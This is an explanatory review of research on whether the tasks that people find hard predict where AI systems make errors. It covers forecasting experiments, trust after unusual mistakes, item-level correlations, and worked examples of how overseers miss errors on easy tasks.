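These slopes mean that when 10 percentage points more people failed a problem, forecasts fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The slope for ChatGPT would have been zero if participants had thought that human difficulty was irrelevant to its performance. Their average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, close to the true figure of 82%. But they overestimated its success on problems that people found easy and underestimated it on those that people found hard, as in the example above. An overseer who used these forecasts to choose which problems to check would start with the ones hardest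 for people, and would find about as many errors as by choosing at random.

The slope for ChatGPT is about half the slope for other people, but part of that difference seems to come from a belief that machines are good at mathematics. People who think an agent is very able expect it to do fairly well even on hard problems, which flattens the slope. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. The slope of their predictions about other people was −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. People may therefore project their own sense of difficulty onto AI more than the raw slopes suggest.

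The design may also have encouraged participants to rely on difficulty, because they had to solve each problem before making a forecast. In Tullis and Feder's trivia experiments, people who answered a question before predicting whether others knew the answer relied more on their own experience. An overseer who glances at a task without attempting it might rely on difficulty less. Participants also used something other than difficulty. Their forecasts correlated somewhat with ChatGPT's actual results, though much less than forecasts about people correlated with people's results. Difficulty could not have helped them here, so they may have known something else about which problems a language model would get wrong.

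GPT-3.5 is an old model, so its scores on these problems aren't a guide to current systems. In newer models, human difficulty and AI accuracy can be related without matching closely. In the Dutch word puzzles of *The Shared Word* (2026), for example, models were generally more accurate on items that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the items that all three human attempts had missed. Dreyfuss and Raux's main finding concerns people's expectations rather than the model's abilities. Those expectations may have changed too, since the forecasts date from December 2023, when most people had used chatbots for a year at most.

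### How one result changes a forecast

The two-type example predicts that failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones will change people's minds the most. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants a hard problem and asked how likely it was that the agent had solved it. They then showed the agent's answer to another problem, either one of the easiest or one of the hardest in the set, said whether the answer was correct, and asked for a new forecast on the first problem.

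Forecasts about both ChatGPT and people moved as predicted. After ChatGPT solved a problem, forecasts about it rose by an extra 1.6 points for every 10 points of difficulty in that problem. After it failed, they fell by 0.8 points less for every 10 points of difficulty. The easy and hard problems differed greatly in difficulty, so success on a hard problem raised forecasts by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, while failure on an easy problem lowered them by only about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

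The difference between the effects of the two failures is rather small. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may also have generalised directly from one problem to similar ones. Since they were always forecasting a hard problem, a failure on another hard problem would have seemed more relevant, which would have partly offset the extra amount by which a failure on an easy problem lowered their forecasts. The same habit would have made successes on hard problems more persuasive.

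People who project human difficulty onto AI may also misjudge where to use it. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully can never settle on using AI for one kind of task and people for another, even if that would work best. If the AI beats people on hard tasks, the observer concludes that it must also beat them on easy ones, and gives it both. If it does worse than people on the tasks it gets, the observer stops using it. An observer who expects little of the AI may never try it, so nothing can correct that expectation. In a later experiment, fewer participants handed everything to the AI when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box".

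### Mistakes that no person would make

People could project features other than difficulty, such as similarity. A person who misunderstands a question usually mistakes it for a similar one, so a wildly irrelevant answer suggests that something is badly wrong with the person. Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on the parenting website ParentData, to test whether people draw the same conclusion about AI.

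Dewey matched each user's question to a library of questions and displayed an answer that people had already checked, so its typical error was to give a good answer to the wrong question. For example, two users wanted to know which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey told one where in the car to install the seat and gave the other a discussion of baby food brands. Neither answer is useful, but a person might conceivably make the first mistake.

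The researchers found five such pairs among real conversations. In each pair, the users wanted the same thing and parents had rated the two answers as equally useless, but the parents thought a reasonable person was much more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other. The researchers then recruited 905 parents and expectant parents and showed each three useful answers followed by two useless ones. In the useless answers, 451 participants saw the more reasonable mistakes and the other 454 saw the less reasonable ones.

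Both groups lost confidence in the chatbot, but the group that saw less reasonable mistakes lowered its estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more and its trust by 75% more. At the end, participants chose between a link to the chatbot and one to a collection of parenting articles. In the group that saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% in the other group. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used it. Because so few people used it, the choice of link is stronger evidence than the later use.

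Dreyfuss and Raux argue that participants overreacted, because Dewey was accurate overall and its strange mistakes were no more a sign of poor quality than its ordinary ones. This seems right for Dewey, whose errors came from a matching process that measured similarity differently from the way people do. But a strange error in another system might indicate poor quality, and participants knew little about how Dewey worked.

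Raux told Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, that developers may want to give extra weight in training to the mistakes that damage trust most. If this removed errors on tasks humans find easy, rather than making those errors look more reasonable, overseers could also predict AI failures more accurately from how hard a task is for humans.

### Easy errors are easier to notice

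Researchers who study automation found a similar pattern long before chatbots. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported two experiments in which people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid err on easy trials trusted it less on the difficult trials and disagreed with it more, and their performance got worse as a result.

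This looks like projection, since people's distrust spread from the easy trials to the difficult ones. But people also notice errors more readily on tasks they can do themselves, and may not realise when the aid has failed on a difficult trial. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of how the brain responds to automated agents' errors, says such errors stand out on easy tasks. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* likewise attributes the greater loss of trust after errors on easy tasks to how noticeable those errors are.

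*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that shows how much noticing matters. The researchers collected sentences in which shoppers described a jacket or a laptop they wanted to buy. In some, the product was easy to identify, as in one asking for "lots of pockets and a hood". In others it was difficult, meaning that 70% to 80% of people identified it correctly, or effectively impossible, as in "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Participants saw ten sentences of each kind, each with a label, and said whether they agreed with the label. They then estimated how many of the 30 labels were right.

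Eight of the 30 labels were wrong, so the true accuracy was always 73%. Only the location of the errors varied.

| Where the eight errors were | Accuracy that participants perceived | Labels they accepted among the ten sentences with the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 21% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 58% |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 67% |

In each set with errors, only two of the ten sentences were labeled correctly, so a perfect judge would have accepted 20% of the labels. Participants came very close to this on the easy sentences. On average, they accepted at least 3.8 of the eight wrong labels on the difficult sentences and at least 4.7 on the impossible ones. Some said they had agreed with the label when in doubt.

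People can't hold an error against a system if they haven't spotted it, so these results would make sense even if nobody projected their own difficulties onto the system. Participants also didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced the labels. Their comments contain one hint of projection. When Papenmeier and colleagues asked why some labels were wrong, participants pointed to the same vague wording and missing context that had made the sentences hard for them.

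Agreeing when in doubt is itself a problem for overseers. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people may rely on automation more when a task seems hard, even when they would do better without it, but they may also lose trust if they notice it making more errors. An overseer could therefore expect a system to fail on hard tasks and still accept its answers to them, because they can't tell which answers are wrong.

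Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment avoids this problem. Participants learned whether each answer was right, so they didn't have to spot the errors, and their forecasts still changed more after a failure on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem. The parenting experiment is less clear-cut because participants had to judge the answers themselves. Someone reading quickly might mistake advice about installing a car seat for a useful answer, but would hardly make that mistake with advice about baby food.

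### An experiment that found no penalty for easy errors

If errors on easy tasks are especially damaging, people should be less willing to use a system after seeing it make them than after seeing it make errors on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) preregistered this prediction for *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* but did not find the effect.

In one study, 577 American adults saw an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. In the first phase, they watched it attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching diagrams of seven. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants guessed in advance whether each attempt would succeed, and at the end they saw a summary of the results.

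In the second phase, participants bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams. They could use it if their bid met a randomly drawn price, and they earned $0.50 each time it succeeded. This gives people a reason to bid what they think the tool is worth to them, so a higher bid suggests more confidence in it.

Participants bid less after seeing more errors, averaging $0.27 after one, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It made little difference whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks. Those who had seen errors on easy tasks bid $0.23 and those who had seen errors on hard tasks bid $0.25, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). The gap was no wider among participants who had seen several errors than among those who had seen one.

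The experiment could have missed a small penalty. Anthis and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a difference of about five cents, and two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three. They also found some signs of a penalty. In a survey before and after the tasks, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be to them changed less favourably after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones, but this finding came from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs to be replicated.

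### Why the results differ

The experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because they showed participants different evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux revealed a single result, so participants who saw an easy failure saw nothing else. Anthis and colleagues showed everyone the same ten tasks, so a tool that failed the easy diagrams had succeeded on the hard ones. Participants who assume that AI finds hard what humans find hard should be impressed by that success.

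In the two-type example, an observer assigns a probability of 0.47 to the high type after seeing an easy failure and a hard success, but 0.35 after seeing an easy success and a hard failure. The agent that made the easy error is rated higher because its success on the hard task more than makes up for that error. When agents attempt the same tasks, an observer who uses the logistic formula needs only the number of successes to judge ability. So a person could fully project human difficulty onto AI, see five errors out of ten, and bid the same amount whichever tasks the agent failed.

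So the null result isn't strong evidence against projection. It counts more directly against the reason Anthis and colleagues gave for their prediction, that easy errors would make the tool seem unpredictable and people would therefore pay less for it. The same reasoning casts doubt on projection as an explanation for Papenmeier and colleagues' result, since their three groups also saw the same sentences and the same number of errors. A better explanation for that result is that people notice hard errors less often than easy ones. In the diagram experiment, participants learned how the tool had done, which would have removed most of that difference.

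How much the tasks vary in difficulty for humans may matter too. In the mathematics experiment, about 9% of people failed the typical easy problem that ChatGPT had got wrong, while 77% failed the typical hard one. A seven-box diagram takes longer to draw than a three-box one, but most adults can draw both. An observer who projects human difficulty onto AI would therefore see little difference between an AI failing at one and failing at the other.

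Another problem is that an average bid measures confidence in the tool as a whole, so two people can make the same average bid while disagreeing about which outputs to check. After seeing the tool fail on simple diagrams, one participant might conclude that it is bad at simple diagrams and good at complex ones. Another might conclude that it is mediocre overall and still expect it to do worst on the complex ones.

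In their own explanation, Anthis and colleagues separate two things that jaggedness can affect. Alignment is how well a system's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected. Clarity is how sure the user is about what the system can and cannot do. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, since it excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know what to expect. People need fewer examples to gain clarity when a system matches their expectations, but they can also gain it through experience or because the pattern is obvious.

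In the diagram experiment, the pattern was fairly obvious in both conditions because the errors fell at one end of a scale that anyone could see. Errors on easy tasks defied people's expectations but may have left them just as clear about the tool's limits as errors on hard tasks did. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by tying errors to something harder to spot, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or by scattering them at random. They expect people would then rely on the tool less, and that this effect would be larger than any from putting the errors on easy tasks.

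## Does human difficulty predict AI errors?

People expect AI to do worse on tasks that humans find hard, and in most studies that compare the two, it does. But the correlation across individual items is usually moderate at best, and it varies by task and model. Dreyfuss and Raux found no correlation for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. An overseer who first checks the items that humans find hard will usually find more errors than one who checks at random, but may still miss most of them.

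The best-known early study, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2024), tested several generations of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. It graded each item by features that make it hard for people, such as the number of carries in an addition problem. The models did better on items that are easier for people, but even the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy items on which they made no errors. Those models are now several generations old, so their error rates are out of date, but later work on newer models has mostly found the same trend.

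### People and models often fail on the same items

Some of the clearest item-by-item evidence comes from abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 short puzzles to eight language models and to 120 people, each of whom did 40. Every puzzle had the beginning and end of a story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or Alec's phone rang during a performance. (The phone is the right answer.)

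People got 78.8% of the puzzles right. Across the 160 puzzles, the share of people who were right correlated at 0.67 with the share of models that were right, after adjusting for puzzle length. People averaged 48.7% on puzzles that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% on puzzles that at least three-quarters of the models got right.

An overseer usually checks one model rather than eight. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, the correlation was 0.53. People averaged 82.5% on the puzzles it got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. These averages imply that DeepSeek-R1 failed only about 17 of the 160 puzzles, so the correlation depends heavily on those few failures.

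Some of the agreement may also come from ambiguous or mislabeled puzzles. The model's errors fell on puzzles that split people about evenly between the two options, as guessing would. A puzzle like that may have two defensible answers, or its official answer may be wrong, in which case both people and models will appear to fail. The original dataset was filtered to keep the pairs of explanations that an older model was worst at telling apart, which could have let in more of these cases. An overseer who checked such items first would find many debatable questions along with the real mistakes.

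In everyday reasoning, the link looks very strong or fairly modest depending on how researchers group the questions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, wrote 433 questions about ordinary events, such as which way a painting lies from Ali after Ali turns around. They put them to 142 people and 46 language models. The questions fell into 11 categories, each with two formats, which makes 22 groups. For one small open model, gemma-4-12b, the group averages correlated 0.89 with people's accuracy. (The model's score here was how strongly it favoured the right answer, rather than whether it got the answer right.)

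The agreement is weaker for single questions. In a follow-up with 96 questions, many differing only in an irrelevant detail, the same model's correlation with people was 0.40. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so the gap between them only roughly shows how much grouping matters.

The 0.89 is also a best case, because gemma-4-12b matched people more closely than any other model in the study. This was partly because it did poorly at the task, averaging 61% compared with 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% but matched people less closely. Studdiford and Lupyan explain that the best models avoided mistakes that people often made. If this happens in other tasks too, human difficulty could become a worse predictor of AI errors as systems overtake people. However, a model that makes few errors will show a lower correlation in any case.

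The link is weaker in competition mathematics. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models on 2,000 hard problems already rated on a difficulty scale designed for human contestants. The models generally did worse at higher difficulty levels, but not consistently; the rank correlation between level and average accuracy was −0.52. Across individual problems, the correlation between level and the share of models that failed was only 0.34. Li and colleagues conclude that difficulty for humans and difficulty for models are related but not equivalent. However, the levels are ratings rather than records of how many people failed, and researchers sometimes have language models assign such ratings. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from ratings that misjudge how hard the problems are for people.

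### Tasks that take people longer

The other measure of human difficulty is the time a task takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used it to introduce a widely cited measure of AI progress. METR timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks that ranged from seconds to many hours, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. The agents almost always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes, and rarely succeeded at those that took over four hours. The logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in the agents' average success. Those thresholds are long out of date, but they illustrate how steeply success can fall as tasks take people longer.

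METR summarises each system by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which the system succeeds half the time. The curve behind it has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic formula that Kumar and colleagues used for people, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

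In the 2025 work, the length at which a system succeeded 80% of the time was roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon, which makes b about 0.86. A system with that value and a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 93% of half-hour tasks and 98% of six-minute tasks. A manager who gave it only tasks of half an hour or less would be far below the horizon, but the system would still fail about one in 14 of the half-hour tasks. The manager couldn't use human time to predict which ones, because they all take people equally long.

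### A link that depends on the model

On the same task, human difficulty can predict one model's errors but not another's. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, by Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), tests this with obfuscated code, which is rewritten to be harder to read without changing what it does. The rewriting may replace names with meaningless or misleading ones, or break up the order of the program's steps. In an earlier study, 50 computer science students had tried to predict the output of 20 short programs, each in five versions. Le and colleagues gave the same 100 versions to seven small models.

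For the four models trained to reason before answering, accuracy on each version had a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 with the students' accuracy. For the other three, two of which were built specifically for code, the correlation was 0.02 to 0.10. Le and colleagues take this as evidence that models trained to reason struggle for the same reasons people do, and that the others fail for different reasons. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the near-zero correlations. One reasoning model got only about 5% of the answers right but had a correlation of 0.30, while a general-purpose model that got 12% to 23% right had a correlation of 0.08.

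A higher correlation didn't make a model easier to oversee. The model with a correlation of 0.47 was right only 3% to 6% of the time, so an overseer would have to reject nearly everything it produced, regardless of difficulty. The most accurate model was right 52% to 64% of the time but had a lower correlation, 0.37. All seven models are tiny by current standards, with at most eight billion parameters.

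The students' results also show that difficulty depends on which humans are tested. Misleading names lowered the beginners' accuracy from 34% on the original code to 26%, but raised the most experienced students' accuracy from 40% to 56%. These groups were small, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The two most accurate models did worse with misleading names, as the beginners did, and lost more than ten percentage points. An experienced programmer who judged the misleading versions by their own results would not expect this drop.

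### What extra reasoning changes

Most current models can spend extra time reasoning before they answer, and this changes which items they fail as well as how many. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) studied this change using questions from the mathematics section of South Korea's college entrance exam. For 339 of these questions, the exam authority publishes the share of examinees who got them wrong. These error rates are based on hundreds of thousands of people, so they measure human difficulty far better than a few dozen volunteers' results could.

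The models answered each question twice, once almost immediately and once after extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 8.8% to 93.2% and that of a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro from 37.4% to 99.4%. The examinees' error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy from question to question without extended reasoning and 18% with it, or correlations of about 0.52 and 0.42. Human difficulty therefore still helped predict the models' accuracy when they reasoned at length, but less well.

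Reasoning helped most on moderately difficult questions and less on easier or harder ones. On the hardest questions, a small model that reasoned could beat a model four times its size that did not. On easier questions, reasoning sometimes made a model abandon a correct answer, which Park and colleagues call overthinking. More reasoning therefore removes most of a model's errors but can add a few on easier questions, which an overseer would probably not check.

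The models wrote more on questions that people found hard. For each additional percentage point of examinees who failed a question, the models wrote about 100 more tokens (word fragments), with a correlation of 0.59. The length of their output thus followed human difficulty somewhat more closely than their errors did. Arthur also found that every model wrote more on the abductive puzzles that took people longer, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.55.

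Park and colleagues also devised a score for whether a model's remaining errors fall on the questions that people also find hard. Some models with almost the same accuracy had nearly opposite scores, because one failed on the questions that examinees failed, while another solved the hardest questions and missed easy ones. How well human difficulty predicts errors therefore depends on the model and the kind of task. If a company replaced one model with another of equal accuracy, starting with the hard cases might no longer help its reviewers find errors.

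The exam authority doesn't publish error rates for the questions worth the fewest marks, which are generally the easiest, so they aren't among the 339 questions. This limitation matters for overseers because the results can't show how often models fail on questions that almost everyone gets right.

### Measured difficulty and judged difficulty

Overseers usually have to rely on perceived difficulty. The Korean exam allows a rough comparison of perceived and measured difficulty, because examiners assign each question points partly based on how hard they think it is. Points explained 15% of the variation in the models' accuracy without extra reasoning and 5% with it, while the examinees' actual error rates explained 27% and 18%. The comparison is a little unfair to the examiners, because all 339 questions were worth either three or four points, which is too coarse a scale to capture small differences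 in difficulty.

Experts who can make finer distinctions seem to do better. *SciPredict* tested 15 models on 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts answered questions in their own subfields and rated each one's difficulty and "feasibility", meaning how well someone could predict the outcome without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. These ratings also predicted the models' accuracy, which the models' own ratings did not do reliably.

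This is the best evidence that judged difficulty can be a valid cue, but the conditions were favourable. The experts had just tried to answer the questions, which an overseer with a long queue won't have done. The trend was also measured across five rating levels rather than single questions. And since the models got only 14% to 26% of the answers right, an overseer's main task would have been to find the few reliable answers.

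Some questions are very hard for people but don't look hard. In one of Studdiford and Lupyan's questions, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose colder. When the question was about stew instead, fewer than 1% chose colder, presumably because people assume that stew is on the stove. Few overseers would guess that the second question is harder, and most would get it wrong themselves. Such details also affected the models' accuracy, in a moderately similar way. So people and models can share a weakness that raises the correlation between their errors but doesn't help an overseer, who can't see that the question is hard or recognise the wrong answer.

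### Comparing the results

The table gives each result so that a positive number means more machine errors on items that are harder for people.

| Task | Models | Measure of human difficulty | Result for groups of items | Result for single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning (Studdiford and Lupyan) | gemma-4-12b | Share of people who failed | 0.89 | 0.40, on a separate set |
| Abductive reasoning (Arthur) | Eight models together | Share of people who failed | – | 0.67 |
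| Abductive reasoning (Arthur) | DeepSeek-R1 | Share of people who failed | – | 0.53 |
| Korean exam, quick answers (Park and colleagues) | Average of many models | Share of examinees who failed | – | About 0.52 |
| Korean exam, extra reasoning (Park and colleagues) | Average of many models | Share of examinees who failed | – | About 0.42 |
| Competition mathematics (Li and colleagues) | Average of 35 models | Assigned difficulty level | 0.52 | 0.34 |
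| Obfuscated code (Le and colleagues) | Four small reasoning models | Share of students who failed | – | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Obfuscated code (Le and colleagues) | Three other small models | Share of students who failed | – | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Predicting experiments (*SciPredict*) | 15 models | Experts' ratings | More errors at harder ratings | – |
| School mathematics (Dreyfuss and Raux) | GPT-3.5 | Share of people who failed | – | About 0 |

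These correlations aren't comparable across studies, so they don't show that difficulty is a better guide in everyday reasoning than in mathematics. Some are for one model and others for an average of many, some are for groups of items and others for single items, and the range of difficulty differs between studies. Each of these differences can change a correlation greatly, even when human difficulty is just as useful to an overseer.

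### How a strong trend can leave single failures unpredictable

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs at each of ten levels of human difficulty. It gets 1% wrong at the easiest level, 2% at the next, and so on up to 10% at the hardest, which makes 55 errors in 1,000 outputs. The error rate rises in a straight line with difficulty, so the correlation between the two is 1.

An overseer has to judge individual outputs, and for these the correlation between difficulty and error is only 0.13. Even at the hardest level, 90 of the 100 outputs are right, and an overseer can't use the level to tell them from the ten that are wrong. Checking the 200 outputs at the two hardest levels would catch 19 of the 55 errors and miss 36, while checking 200 at random would catch 11 on average. The AUC is 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

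The next table shows what happens to these figures when a researcher analyses the same system differently, or when the tasks or the system change.

| Version of the example | Correlation of difficulty with error | AUC for one system's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs from one system | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Average for each level | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Average of 35 such systems for each item | 0.60 | 0.66 |
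| Only the three hardest levels | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| A system with a tenth as many errors at each level | 0.04 | 0.65 |

Averaging over items raises the correlation because it removes the luck in which outputs fail. Averaging over systems has a similar effect. The 0.60 figure is based on the assumption that the 35 systems fail independently at each level, but real models share many weaknesses, so the effect in practice may differ. Neither kind of averaging helps someone overseeing a single system, because they still have to find its errors one at a time.

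Averages over models can also hide large differences between them. Li and colleagues describe two mathematics problems, each solved by 13 of their 35 models. By that count the problems are equally hard, yet four of the stronger models solved the first and failed the second. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying one model and running it many times. *Evaluating Multimodal Generative AI with Korean Educational Standards*, published in 2025, did this with GPT-4o, collecting twelve answers to each exam question under each of ten instructions and comparing the error rates with those of human examinees. Repeated runs measure a model's chance of failing a question much better than a single attempt, which is all an overseer usually sees.

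Difficulty is a less useful cue when tasks span only a narrow range of it. In the example, an overseer whose outputs all come from the three hardest levels can barely use difficulty to choose between them, since their error rates are 8%, 9% and 10%. The problems in *RIDE* came from a collection chosen for being hard, which may be one reason for its low item-level figure. METR's tasks ranged from seconds to many hours, which was wide enough for a strong trend to appear. Many overseers see only a narrow range. A lawyer who reviews only contract summaries sees tasks of similar difficulty, so a strong trend across every kind of legal work will be of little help.

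High accuracy lowers the correlation for a different reason. In the last row of the table, the system still fails ten times as often at the hardest level as at the easiest, and difficulty separates its errors from its correct answers almost as well as before. The correlation falls from 0.13 to 0.04 only because errors are so rare. With extra reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% of the 339 Korean questions right, which leaves about two errors. No cue could correlate strongly with its errors unless it picked out those two questions almost alone. A weak correlation for a very accurate model is therefore not good evidence that human difficulty has stopped mattering. To test whether it has, researchers should report the AUC or the error rate at each level of difficulty, and use enough items to observe more than a handful of failures.

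Within a level of human difficulty, which items a model fails often depends on details that people would hardly notice. Li and colleagues reworded some of their problems without changing the reasoning required. Accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on the problems that had been easiest for a panel of ten models. If the rewording made no difference to people, as the researchers assume, no measure of human difficulty could have predicted those extra failures.

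### A valid cue that misses most of the errors

Even a cue that separates safe items from risky ones fairly well can lead an overseer to miss most of the errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 900 for easy tasks and 100 for hard ones. It gets 1% of the easy tasks and 8% of the hard ones wrong, which makes 9 errors on easy tasks and 8 on hard ones. An overseer who checks only the hard tasks would miss 9 of the 17 errors.

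Difficulty is a valid cue here, since a hard output is eight times as likely to be wrong as an easy one. An overseer with time for 100 checks should use them on the hard outputs, where they will find 8 errors. Checking 100 randomly chosen easy outputs would find 1 on average. But an overseer who checks only the hard outputs will miss 9 of the 17 errors, or 53%.

This happens because there are so many easy tasks. If h is the share of tasks that are hard, and hard tasks fail k times as often as easy ones, then the share of all errors that lie among the easy tasks is

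(1 − h) / (1 − h + h·k)

If one task in ten is hard (h = 0.1) and hard tasks fail 8 times as often as easy ones (k = 8), easy tasks account for 0.9 / 1.7, or 53%, of the errors. Hard tasks would account for most of the errors only if they failed more than nine times as often as easy ones. Even if they failed 20 times as often, 31% of the errors would still be on easy tasks.

Human difficulty misleads an overseer who assumes that easy outputs are safe because they are less likely to be wrong. The overseer's own results may encourage this assumption. For example, they might check 100 hard outputs, find 8 errors, and correctly conclude that they were right to look there. They find no errors among the easy outputs because they haven't checked any. If they correct the 8 errors, the error rate for the whole batch falls from 1.7% to 0.9%, and all the remaining errors are in outputs that nobody has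 read.

A small spot check may not correct the impression. If the overseer also checks 100 of the 900 easy outputs at random, there is about a 35% chance of finding no errors, even though the 900 contain 9. Checking more would eventually reveal the problem, but would find only about one error per 100 checks. To find the errors with fewer checks, the overseer would need a cue other than difficulty that distinguishes the 9 easy tasks the system got wrong from the 891 it got right.

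## Why do AI systems fail on tasks that people find easy?

An overseer looking for the 9 errors among 900 easy tasks needs to know what makes a task hard for a machine. Researchers have found several causes of difficulty that mostly don't affect people, such as a task being rare in a model's training text. Other causes affect both people and machines, which is probably why a task's difficulty for people predicts machine errors at all.

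### What makes a task hard for people

Much of what people find difficult is hard because their memory, stamina and time are limited. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so adding forty numbers without paper is hard even though each step is trivial. They also get tired, so they check the four-hundredth invoice less carefully than the first. Some questions are hard only because few people have spent years studying the subject.

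A language model doesn't necessarily share the limits that make tasks hard for people. It can refer to the whole question while it answers, it doesn't tire, and its training text covers more medicine, law and programming than anyone could read in a lifetime. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025), on about 4,200 exam questions whose difficulty for students was known. For 70% of the US medical licensing exam questions in the hardest third for medical students, more than nine in ten models gave the right answer.

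The opposite mismatch, where models fail questions that people find easy, was very rare. Among the easiest third of questions on each of the four exams, between 0% and 1.3% were answered incorrectly by most of the models. This is somewhat reassuring for overseers, but one model can still fail an easy question that most others get right. Examiners also write questions to find out what people don't know, so they leave out tasks like counting the letters in a word, where AI systems make some of their strangest errors.

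### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this training affects how models do everything else. They predicted that a model would do worse on a task that is rare in that text, or whose right answer is an unlikely string of words, even if the task is purely mechanical.

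One test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. How likely the words are should matter much less to a person who decodes one letter at a time.

GPT-4 also struggled with rare versions of common tasks. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is how people convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. Some messages are encoded by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. Asked to decode a message with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which had almost nothing to do with the original. An overseer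 who read only this fluent sentence would have had no reason to doubt it.

Models that reason before answering are better at these tasks but still show the pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, but it did worse on the rare versions when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

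Newer models have similar trouble with rare programming languages. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in five obscure ones. The easiest problems required only something like adding two numbers. The best models solved every problem in Python, but none solved more than 11.2% in any of the obscure languages, even when given the documentation.

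Rarity is only part of the reason. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so most programmers would struggle with them too. Results also depend on a model's tools. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, a 2026 follow-up, tested six coding agents that could edit files and run programs. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, while Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the obscure code. An overseer therefore can't tell how rarity will affect a system without knowing what tools it has.

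### Letters inside tokens

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model doesn't receive the individual letters, so to count the letters in a word, it must have learned how each token is spelled. Companies split words differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok.

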